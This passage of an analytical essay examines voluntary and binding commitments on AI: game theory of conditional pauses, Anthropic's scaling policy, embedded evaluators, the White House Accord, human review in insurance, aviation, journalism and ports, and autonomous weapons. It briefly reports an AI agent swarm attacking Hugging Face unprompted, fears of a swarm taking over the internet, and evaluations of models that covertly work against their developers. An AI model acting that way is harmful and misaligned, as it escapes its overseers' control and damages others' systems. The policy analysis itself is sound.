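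The government's claim that little is at stake is hard to accept. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the court in October that no company can promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. They are advocates in the case, but Katsas's reasoning supports their concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried the model might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every advanced language model. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI kept its safety filters in its agreement with the Pentagon. If one of those filters blocked a lawful military use,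 the Pentagon could try the same argument against OpenAI.

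## Pledges that depend on what competitors do

The employees who wanted Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms together knew that each company had reason to fear refusing alone. A conditional commitment, a promise to do something only as long as specified others do the same, is meant for this situation. In AI, the debate over such promises is mostly about whether companies should slow down or stop building more powerful models. That decision affects human control because controlling a system takes information and time, and developers have too little of both when they train new models faster than they can study them.

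### A contract among five firms

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it. On many crowdfunding sites, for example, backers pay only if the project reaches its target, so nobody loses money on one that falls short.

Suppose that five firms are training ever more powerful models and all worry about losing control of them. A firm that stops while a rival continues loses customers to that rival, and the danger remains. The payoffs to each firm, invented for this example, are:

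| The firm | All four others stop | At least one other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 5 | 0 |
| Continues | 4 | 2 |

No firm would stop training alone, because its payoff would be 0 instead of the 2 it gets when all five continue. If the other four stopped, it would stop too, because it would get 5 instead of the 4 it would get by continuing. All five firms can therefore keep training for years even though each would prefer that they all stop.

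Let *q* be one firm's estimate of the chance that all four others will stop. The expected payoff is 5*q* from stopping and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from continuing, so stopping is better only if *q* is above two thirds. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be slightly more than 90 per cent likely to stop.

Now suppose each firm can sign a contract to stop once all five have signed, and to carry on until then. A firm that signs gets 5 if all the others sign and 2 otherwise. A firm that refuses gets 2 either way, because the contract never takes effect without its signature. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, even for a firm that thinks its rivals will almost certainly refuse.

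In this example, an executive who says that only competition keeps the company from stopping has no reason to turn the contract down. A refusal therefore probably means that the executive wants to continue anyway or doubts that the others would keep their word.

Such doubts are reasonable, because a firm can announce that it has stopped and keep training in secret. With these payoffs, no firm wants to cheat if it believes the others are honest. But if each rival has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that all four are honest is 66 per cent, which is too low to make stopping the better choice. Each firm then fears being the only honest one. Inspectors could help even if they caught only half the cheats. A clean report on all four rivals would then raise the chance that all were honest to about 81 per cent, which is high enough to make stopping the better choice again.

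Inspections don't help when a firm prefers to continue training. Suppose one of the five firms thinks the danger is exaggerated and would get 6 by training alone. It won't sign, so a contract that needs five signatures never takes effect. If the contract needed only four, the other firms wouldn't sign either, because they would get 0 if they stopped while this one continued. The lower requirement would work in a market where firms could tolerate one rival that continues. Otherwise, the holdout's incentives have to change, for example through a law. The Pentagon's suppliers had a similar problem, since they could not keep their limits while one of them was willing to sell without any.

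### The letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter rightly called for the pause to include all the key developers and to be public and verifiable. It also asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but few of them could make a major laboratory pause. No major laboratory did, and Musk launched xAI that July.

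Most of the signers did not run an AI laboratory. The letter also gave companies no way to agree to stop only if their competitors did, so a chief executive who signed would have seemed to promise to stop regardless.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so developers could have learned little from them about the risks of stronger models. That is a fair objection to pausing for technical research. But Amodei also says that slowing down now would give the public more time to deliberate, and the public could have used more time in 2023 too.

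### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, regardless of what competitors did. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

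Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

On the day the new policy took effect, Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline for accepting "any lawful use" terms. That week, Anthropic kept an unconditional limit on what its model could do for the Pentagon, despite serious consequences, but gave up an unconditional limit on its own development. A company that pauses development may have no next model to sell, while one that refuses a single use can still compete for every other customer.

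As PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* summarized it, the company's reason was that pausing is basically pointless while everyone else is moving ahead quickly. A company that paused in that situation would be like the firm in the five-firm example that gets 0 because it stopped alone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy relies on published risk reports, which outside reviewers examine in some cases, and on a public roadmap of safety work. According to Anthropic, since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

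A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defended the change, arguing that policies like this one were always supposed to lead to regulation, and that since regulation had become extremely unlikely, it made sense to rely on transparency instead. According to GovAI, however, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which casts some doubt on the claim that regulation is so unlikely. Still, a law based on a company's framework does not have to include the company's promise to pause.

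A critic in the same discussion complained that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause. The critic thought the decision ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders considered a pause a good idea. If the critic is right, version 3.0 removed less than it seems to. The old promise still had some value, because Anthropic could escape it only by rewriting a public document and answering questions about why.

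The new condition has a weakness that a condition about rivals' conduct would not have. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors. If all five firms in the example adopted such a policy, at least four would be free to continue at any moment, and the fifth would be free once its lead was no longer significant. If a significant lead is at least three months and the leading firm is five months ahead, it could pause for about two months before it was free to continue. Under an assurance contract, by contrast, each new signature brings a general halt closer.

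### Pacing instead of pausing

In July 2026, employees revived the idea of a collective slowdown with the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which had over 1,100 signers at launch. These employees could not make commitments on their employers' behalf, and neither could the staff who had earlier urged Google and OpenAI to stand together against the Pentagon.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay, where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12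 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every company that builds the most capable models gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
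3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The second and third depend on other companies and governments. Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination to be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which rivals agree to hold back a product. He also says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. So he calls for a slowdown without committing Anthropic to a particular speed or saying how many rivals would have to join before Anthropic accepted one.

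Starting with evaluators makes sense in the five-firm example, where firms stop only if they trust that the others have stopped. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary cooperation would work better with the verification that permanent evaluators provide. But evaluators have no limit to check until companies agree on one.

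Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy that xAI would follow.

### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic's programme began on 15 October with a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material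 and some details of how its models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR and three other organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
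- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This is useful work, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive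 conversation. An employee who has noticed a breach of the safety rules is unlikely to report it that way. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not met Altman's commitment. He noticed that the company linked the programme to the White House Accord, a later and weaker promise, without mentioning Altman's. If this was deliberate, OpenAI chose to be judged by an easier standard.

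Amodei calls the spread of good practices from one company to others a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one company's unilateral pledge can change what its rivals want to do, which an assurance contract does not attempt.

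OpenAI's evaluators are partial evidence for this. Altman made his promise right after Amodei's, and a reduced version of it was in place two months later. But OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, so it might have invited outsiders in anyway. Inviting evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and no company has yet matched a rival's slower pace in the same way. Another objection, from Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic has the most influence on other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, so it has to race to build more powerful models too, which encourages the others to speed up.

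### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
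- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The signers say they will do this whether or not a law requires it, and nothing in the four layers depends on what competitors do. Each signer's promises under the Accord are therefore unconditional, and none of them commits it to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

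Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It names no common auditor or testing method, so each company picks its own auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signers have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several technology leaders, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended the meeting without signing. The Accord took effect without them, which is an advantage of promises without a trigger. Their absence matters little for controls that mainly protect against a company's own models, but an agreement on speed would be more vulnerable to companies staying out.

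By early December the signers had mostly set themselves dates. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards and the target for each board committee's first meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work or under contract, so the other four had more to do to meet the auditor deadline.

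### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as security and outside testing. Their record gives some idea of what to expect from later pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed scheme based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half.

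The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero, so low scores may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. In either case, a rival deciding whether to trust the promise can't see whether the company is keeping it.

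The Accord could have the same problem. Its auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval is therefore more useful to competitors, although it covers only one company so far.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. A law could bind the firm that prefers to continue, at least within the country that passed it, and would spare companies the legal risk of a private agreement. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop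 if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would have to take the company's word for what it believed, and the critic had made the same complaint about the original promise to pause.

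## Professional declarations that a human must decide

Nobody outside Anthropic can rule that the time has come for it to stop training models. But if a doctor lets software treat a patient unsupervised and it does harm, a licensing board can end her career and a court can make her pay damages, whatever she believed at the time. Doctors, pilots, journalists and dockworkers have all taken positions on what must stay in human hands, but they differ greatly in what they can do to an employer that ignores them.

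### What a profession has that a list of signers lacks

People who sign an open letter put only their reputation at risk. Members of an organized occupation may also be subject to four kinds of power:

| Power | Who uses it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise | A public authority | The member, and the employer too if the law reserves a task for licence holders |
| Legal liability | Courts, when an injured person sues | The member, and often the employer |
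| Professional discipline | The association | Only the member |
| Collective agreement | The union, through arbitration or strikes | The employer |

Professionals are harder to replace when their tasks are reserved for licence holders. An airline can replace a pilot only with another licensed pilot, just as California had to find a licensed professional for an execution in 2006. If every licence holder would risk losing their licence by doing what the employer wants, a willing substitute may be hard to find.

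A law that reserves a decision for a licensed person does not ensure that the person actually decides, because the employer still sets the caseload, buys the software and chooses whom to promote. A statute or collective agreement can govern those choices, but an association's code of ethics cannot.

### The physician's final decision

In October 2025, the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, replaced its 2019 position on AI with the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). The statement introduces the term "Physician-in-the-Loop" and requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. Final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician".

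Besides a doctor's signature, the World Medical Association (WMA) wants doctors to be able to question and override the software, and to keep practising the skills they would need without it, for instance in simulations. In the terms used for human control of weapons, the WMA asks for the authority and some of the information that control requires.

The statement is less strict elsewhere. Its preamble allows AI to work "independently" on specific, well-defined tasks as long as a human remains accountable, which is hard to reconcile with a doctor reviewing every output. Administrative systems need only "appropriate human oversight". An insurer could argue that this weaker standard covers its payment decisions, although the WMA also wants patients to be able to dispute an insurer's use of AI. The WMA also cannot enforce the statement by revoking licences.

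The American Medical Association (AMA) is more exact about who the human should be. Its late-2024 policy, reprinted in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier that physician should step in. However, the AMA hedges on whether a physician must be involved at all, saying that "with few exceptions, there generally should be" such a person in the loop.

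When an insurer's automated system recommends limiting or denying care, the American Medical Association (AMA) wants the case to go to a physician who is licensed in that state and works in the relevant specialty. It also wants the patient's own doctor to be able to talk to that reviewer before the decision. In June 2026 the AMA added that it opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. It also wants insurers' tools audited at least once a year.

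Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, writes on the AMA's website that the association's human-in-the-loop policy "ensures that a physician makes a final call". The policy cannot ensure that, because insurers do not answer to the AMA. The AMA concedes in its own rules that voluntary compliance is not sufficient and calls for national regulation.

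Regulation can also let AI make decisions that were reserved for humans. Utah is running a pilot in which AI prescribes autonomously, and AMA delegates have asked for a study of what licensing such systems would mean for the profession. If a state lets software do clinical work in its own right, the software's decisions can go ahead even when a doctor refuses to approve them.

### From an association's position to a California statute

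In 2024 the California Medical Association, which has about 50,000 physicians, sponsored a bill called the "Physicians Make Decisions Act". It concerned utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether treatment is medically necessary before or after paying for it. Anna Yap, an emergency physician, spoke for the association at a Senate hearing on 10 April. According to the association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024), she argued that the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the AI models doctors use to detect disease, while insurers' tools get little independent oversight.

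The bill passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0. At one stage, a page from its author's office at the California State Senate listed no opposition, but by July three insurers' associations opposed it. They would drop their objection only if legislators removed the clause giving a clinician final approval, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). The legislators reworded the clause but kept its substance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September.

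Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an AI, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. California already allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The bill requires that person to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances before deciding. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

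The statute places these duties on the insurer. Regulators can fine it for each failure, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime. The plan must have a medical director with an unrestricted California licence. When it denies treatment, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The statute turned a position that had bound no insurer into a requirement for all California health plans, but the requirement is weaker in one respect. The AMA wants a physician from the relevant specialty, while California accepts other licensed professionals if they are competent to judge the case.

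Regulators must check compliance in their periodic surveys of each plan. No fines under the AI clause appear to be public so far, which may mean that insurers obey it or that nobody has looked closely.

### A second for each denial

The practice that most clearly tests such a law began long before it. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. It worked like this:

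1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis.
2. Software flagged claims in which the procedure did not match the diagnosis.
3. The flagged claims went in batches to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are licensed doctors.
4. The doctor signed the denials electronically without opening the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected about 121,000. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

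Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. If each denial had taken, say, ten minutes, Cigna would have needed about 150 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that manual reviews would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna's own figures for one procedure show that its savings depended on fast reviews. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, real reviews would have cost almost $3.6 million, so it would have been cheaper to keep paying the claims. For small claims, requiring a person to actually decide can therefore change the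 outcome even if no reviewer ever overrules the software.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. But patients could still get the bill, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to appeal. Cigna twice refused to pay for one man's $350 blood test before an outside reviewer found, seven months after the test, that it had been medically necessary.

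If ProPublica's account is right, a human was in the loop for every denial but did not control any of them. The doctors had the authority to overrule the software, but they did not open the files containing the information they needed, and they did not have time to read them. The organizations that warned in 2026 about people rubber-stamping targets for military AI were describing the same failure, with far worse consequences.

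Whether this was legal is still in dispute. A former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the system, but Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet that state's rules. Patients sued in California, where the court would have to consider whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). They also alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would make these decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which the plaintiffs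 could amend.

Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). That could be true even if everything ProPublica reported is true, since matching two codes against a list takes no AI. California's law avoids this gap because it also covers algorithms and other software, and it applies to reviews after treatment. A system like the one ProPublica described would almost certainly break that law, because a doctor can hardly review and consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But someone would have to discover the violation, and the law neither sets a minimum review time nor requires insurers to record how long each review takes. The public knows Cigna's figure only because reporters obtained internal documents.

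At least ten other states have passed laws on the subject, and differences in their wording would matter to a company with such a system. From January 2027, Utah will require anyone who denies a request for treatment to use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A much weaker Oklahoma bill from 2026 required a qualified professional to review each decision but did not require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). A reviewer might be able to comply with such a rule just by clicking and submitting.

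All these laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks to override most state regulation of AI.

### Two pilots or one

Pilots are defending existing US and European regulations that require at least two pilots on airliners. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth so the crew can take turns resting. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. Regulators call this "extended minimum crew operations". In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific hoped to start such flights with the A350 in 2025.

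Aircraft makers have a serious case for leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise. The autopilot flies the aircraft for nearly all of that time, when the workload is low, and newer aircraft can carry out some emergency manoeuvres by themselves. Both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing. Airlines would need fewer pilots for each long flight, which would save money and help where pilots are scarce.

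The main pilots' unions in North America and Europe joined with their international federation in 2023 to oppose leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. They argue that two pilots check each other's work, share the load when something unexpected happens, and can take over if one falls ill. A resting pilot woken by an alarm may need many minutes to think clearly. A lone pilot could also crash the aircraft deliberately, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015 when he locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

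The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of the proposal and published the results in June 2025. It concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpits, that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. The unsolved problems included fatigue, grogginess after waking, detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks. The agency turned to studying how smarter cockpits could make two-pilot flights safer.

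No airline began the planned flights in 2025. The unions' campaign may have made the regulator examine the risks more closely, but it was not the only reason. The two-pilot rule was already law, the makers had to prove their case to the regulator and could not, and an airline that disliked the rule could not switch to a more lenient regulator for flights in Europe. The regulator's finding also depends on the technology, so the makers can try again with a better cockpit.

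### A charter and a contract

In November 2023 the press freedom organization Reporters Without Borders and 16 partners presented the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism. A commission led by Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, wrote it. Under its ten principles, human agency must remain central to editorial decisions, outlets are responsible for everything they publish, and someone independent should evaluate AI systems before a newsroom uses them. Most democracies do not license journalists, so they cannot lose a licence for ignoring the charter.

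The charter has no complaints body and no penalties. It has given editors and unions a text to cite, which is useful when a newsroom writes its own rules, but there is no well-known case of a publisher withdrawing an AI system because of it.

A union contract at the American news outlet Politico rested on much the same principle as the charter but gave journalists stronger protection, because their employer had signed it and an arbitrator could decide whether the company had complied. The contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools affecting their work and human oversight when AI was used to gather news. Politico nevertheless published AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and offered subscribers a tool that generated reports. The union took the company to arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement.

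Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have the strongest agreement. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks in June 2024 after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, used an automated gate to process trucks without union members. In October, about 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days, closing ports from Maine to Texas. The contract they approved in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes, but according to press reports, the terms include at least one additional job for each new crane.

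A comparison with the West Coast suggests that the contract matters. The dockworkers' union there accepted automation in 2008 in return for other benefits, and driverless machines now move containers around the yard at several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The eastern ports have no fully automated terminal. Land prices and traffic also differ between the coasts, so the contracts probably don't explain the whole difference.

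The dockworkers' success has little to do with who makes consequential decisions. A worker whom the contract assigns to a crane may have nothing to decide, and the union's leaders said openly that they were protecting jobs.

### Jobs or the public?

An insurer could say that the doctors and pilots are doing the same thing less openly. Doctors earn money when insurers approve treatment, so a rule that makes denials slow and expensive raises their income. Everybody pays for this through their premiums, and Muney has a point that patients gain when insurers refuse useless care. Pilots' unions lose members if two people can fly a route that used to require three.

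The AMA's policy on liability adds to the suspicion. It holds that physicians who had no reason to know of concerns about an AI tool should not be liable for how it performs. The WMA insists that final responsibility lies with the physician but also wants developers and hospitals to share the liability. This raises the question of why physicians should keep the final say without bearing all of the liability. One reasonable answer is that a doctor whose hospital orders her to use a tool cannot inspect or repair it, and the AMA would place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

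Motives are hard to prove and may not matter much, since a rule can protect both a pilot's salary and the passengers. It is more useful to compare what happens to the public with and without a human making the decision.

Independent reviewers already re-examine some insurance denials. Researchers could take a random sample of denials from before and after California's law, have outside doctors judge them blind, and compare the change with states that passed no such law. This would test whether the law protected patients by mainly stopping denials that those doctors consider wrong, or raised premiums and doctors' incomes by mainly stopping denials they consider right.

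For treatment, the test is a trial that compares AI alone, doctors alone and doctors using AI. In an early experiment, which Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4, 74 per cent for those without it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Written cases leave out examining and talking to a patient, so this result doesn't justify removing doctors. But if trials with real patients gave the same result, an association that still insisted on a physician's final decision would need a reason other than safety. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* quotes one such reason, that replacing doctors' decisions would break down the relationship between patient and physician. Patients could be asked whether they value that relationship enough to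 accept more mistakes.

Around 1980 the main US pilots' union made a similar argument for a third crew member on new jets, warning that two would be unsafe. A presidential task force disagreed in 1981, the union accepted its conclusion, and flying became much safer over the following decades with two-person crews. The union was evidently wrong, which is a reason not to take pilots' word about safety now. But in 2025 a regulator with no pilots' jobs to protect came to much the same view as today's unions, and its view is far better evidence for keeping the second pilot than the unions' own claims.

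Self-interest can help a norm last. Signers of the 2018 weapons pledge may have to give up a career to keep it, whereas a pilot who defends the two-pilot rule also defends her own job, so her commitment is less likely to fade. The drawback is that an interest in keeping the job is satisfied once a human is present. Cigna's medical directors had lasting reasons to favour a rule that a doctor must sign each denial, but as Cigna applied it, the rule kept them employed while the software did the work.

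A profession that wanted control as well as employment would ask for measures that cost the employer money but create no new jobs, such as a minimum time for each case and published figures on how often the reviewing doctors overrule the software. A very low rate could mean either that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To find out which, an auditor could add a few obviously wrong recommendations to each batch and count how many the doctors catch.

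## From pledge to binding law on autonomous weapons

California's legislators needed one session and a simple majority to turn a medical association's position into a legal duty for insurers. The signers of the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons wanted governments worldwide to write similar commitments into law, and they made their own promise because such laws did not yet exist. This suggests that the pledge can be judged more forgivingly, since it only has to keep the weapons out of use until a law arrives.

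The argument has three premises:

1. The pledge delays the use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. Governments use the delay to agree on a binding law.
3. The law holds under pressure that would have broken the pledge.

Timing matters too. Let *U* be the year in which the weapons would become common without a pledge, *d* the number of years by which the pledge delays this, and *L* the year in which a law takes effect. If a law has to arrive before the weapons are common, the pledge makes the difference only when

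*U* < *L* < *U* + *d*

A law that arrives before *U* would have been in time without the pledge, and one that arrives after *U* + *d* is too late even with it.

### How far the weapons have spread

Reports from late 2026 agree that autonomous killing is not yet routine but differ on whether it has begun. AI-assisted weapons have hit targets in Ukraine and Gaza, but people still control them remotely, according to OPB's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports activists' claims that armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflict zones, though not widely.

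In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. A weapon that can choose its own targets may still have a pilot who chooses them, and the panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone while operating without that link.

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomy. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often just before impact, so manufacturers add software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that this software raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. A drone with this software is not a lethal autonomous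 weapon, since a person selects the target, but much of the work needed to make a drone follow a vehicle is also needed to make it find one.

AI has spread faster in software that proposes targets, which the 2018 pledge does not cover. The Association for Progressive Communications cites an NBC investigation that found Anthropic's Claude and the Maven system played a role in US and Israeli attacks on Iran.

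Lethal autonomous weapons were still not common eight years after the pledge, but the pledge probably explains little of this. Most signers were AI researchers, and few if any of the firms that build attack drones for these wars signed. Those firms can use published image recognition methods. Armies also have reasons to wait, such as the risk that a drone mistakes friendly soldiers for enemies. To find an effect of the pledge, researchers would have to compare companies that employ many signers with similar companies that employ few, and see which entered weapons work later.

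### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 members can block a proposal. The same few states object year after year. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

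In 2019 the members endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At the previous Review Conference in 2021, a meeting held every five years, the members failed to agree on negotiations.

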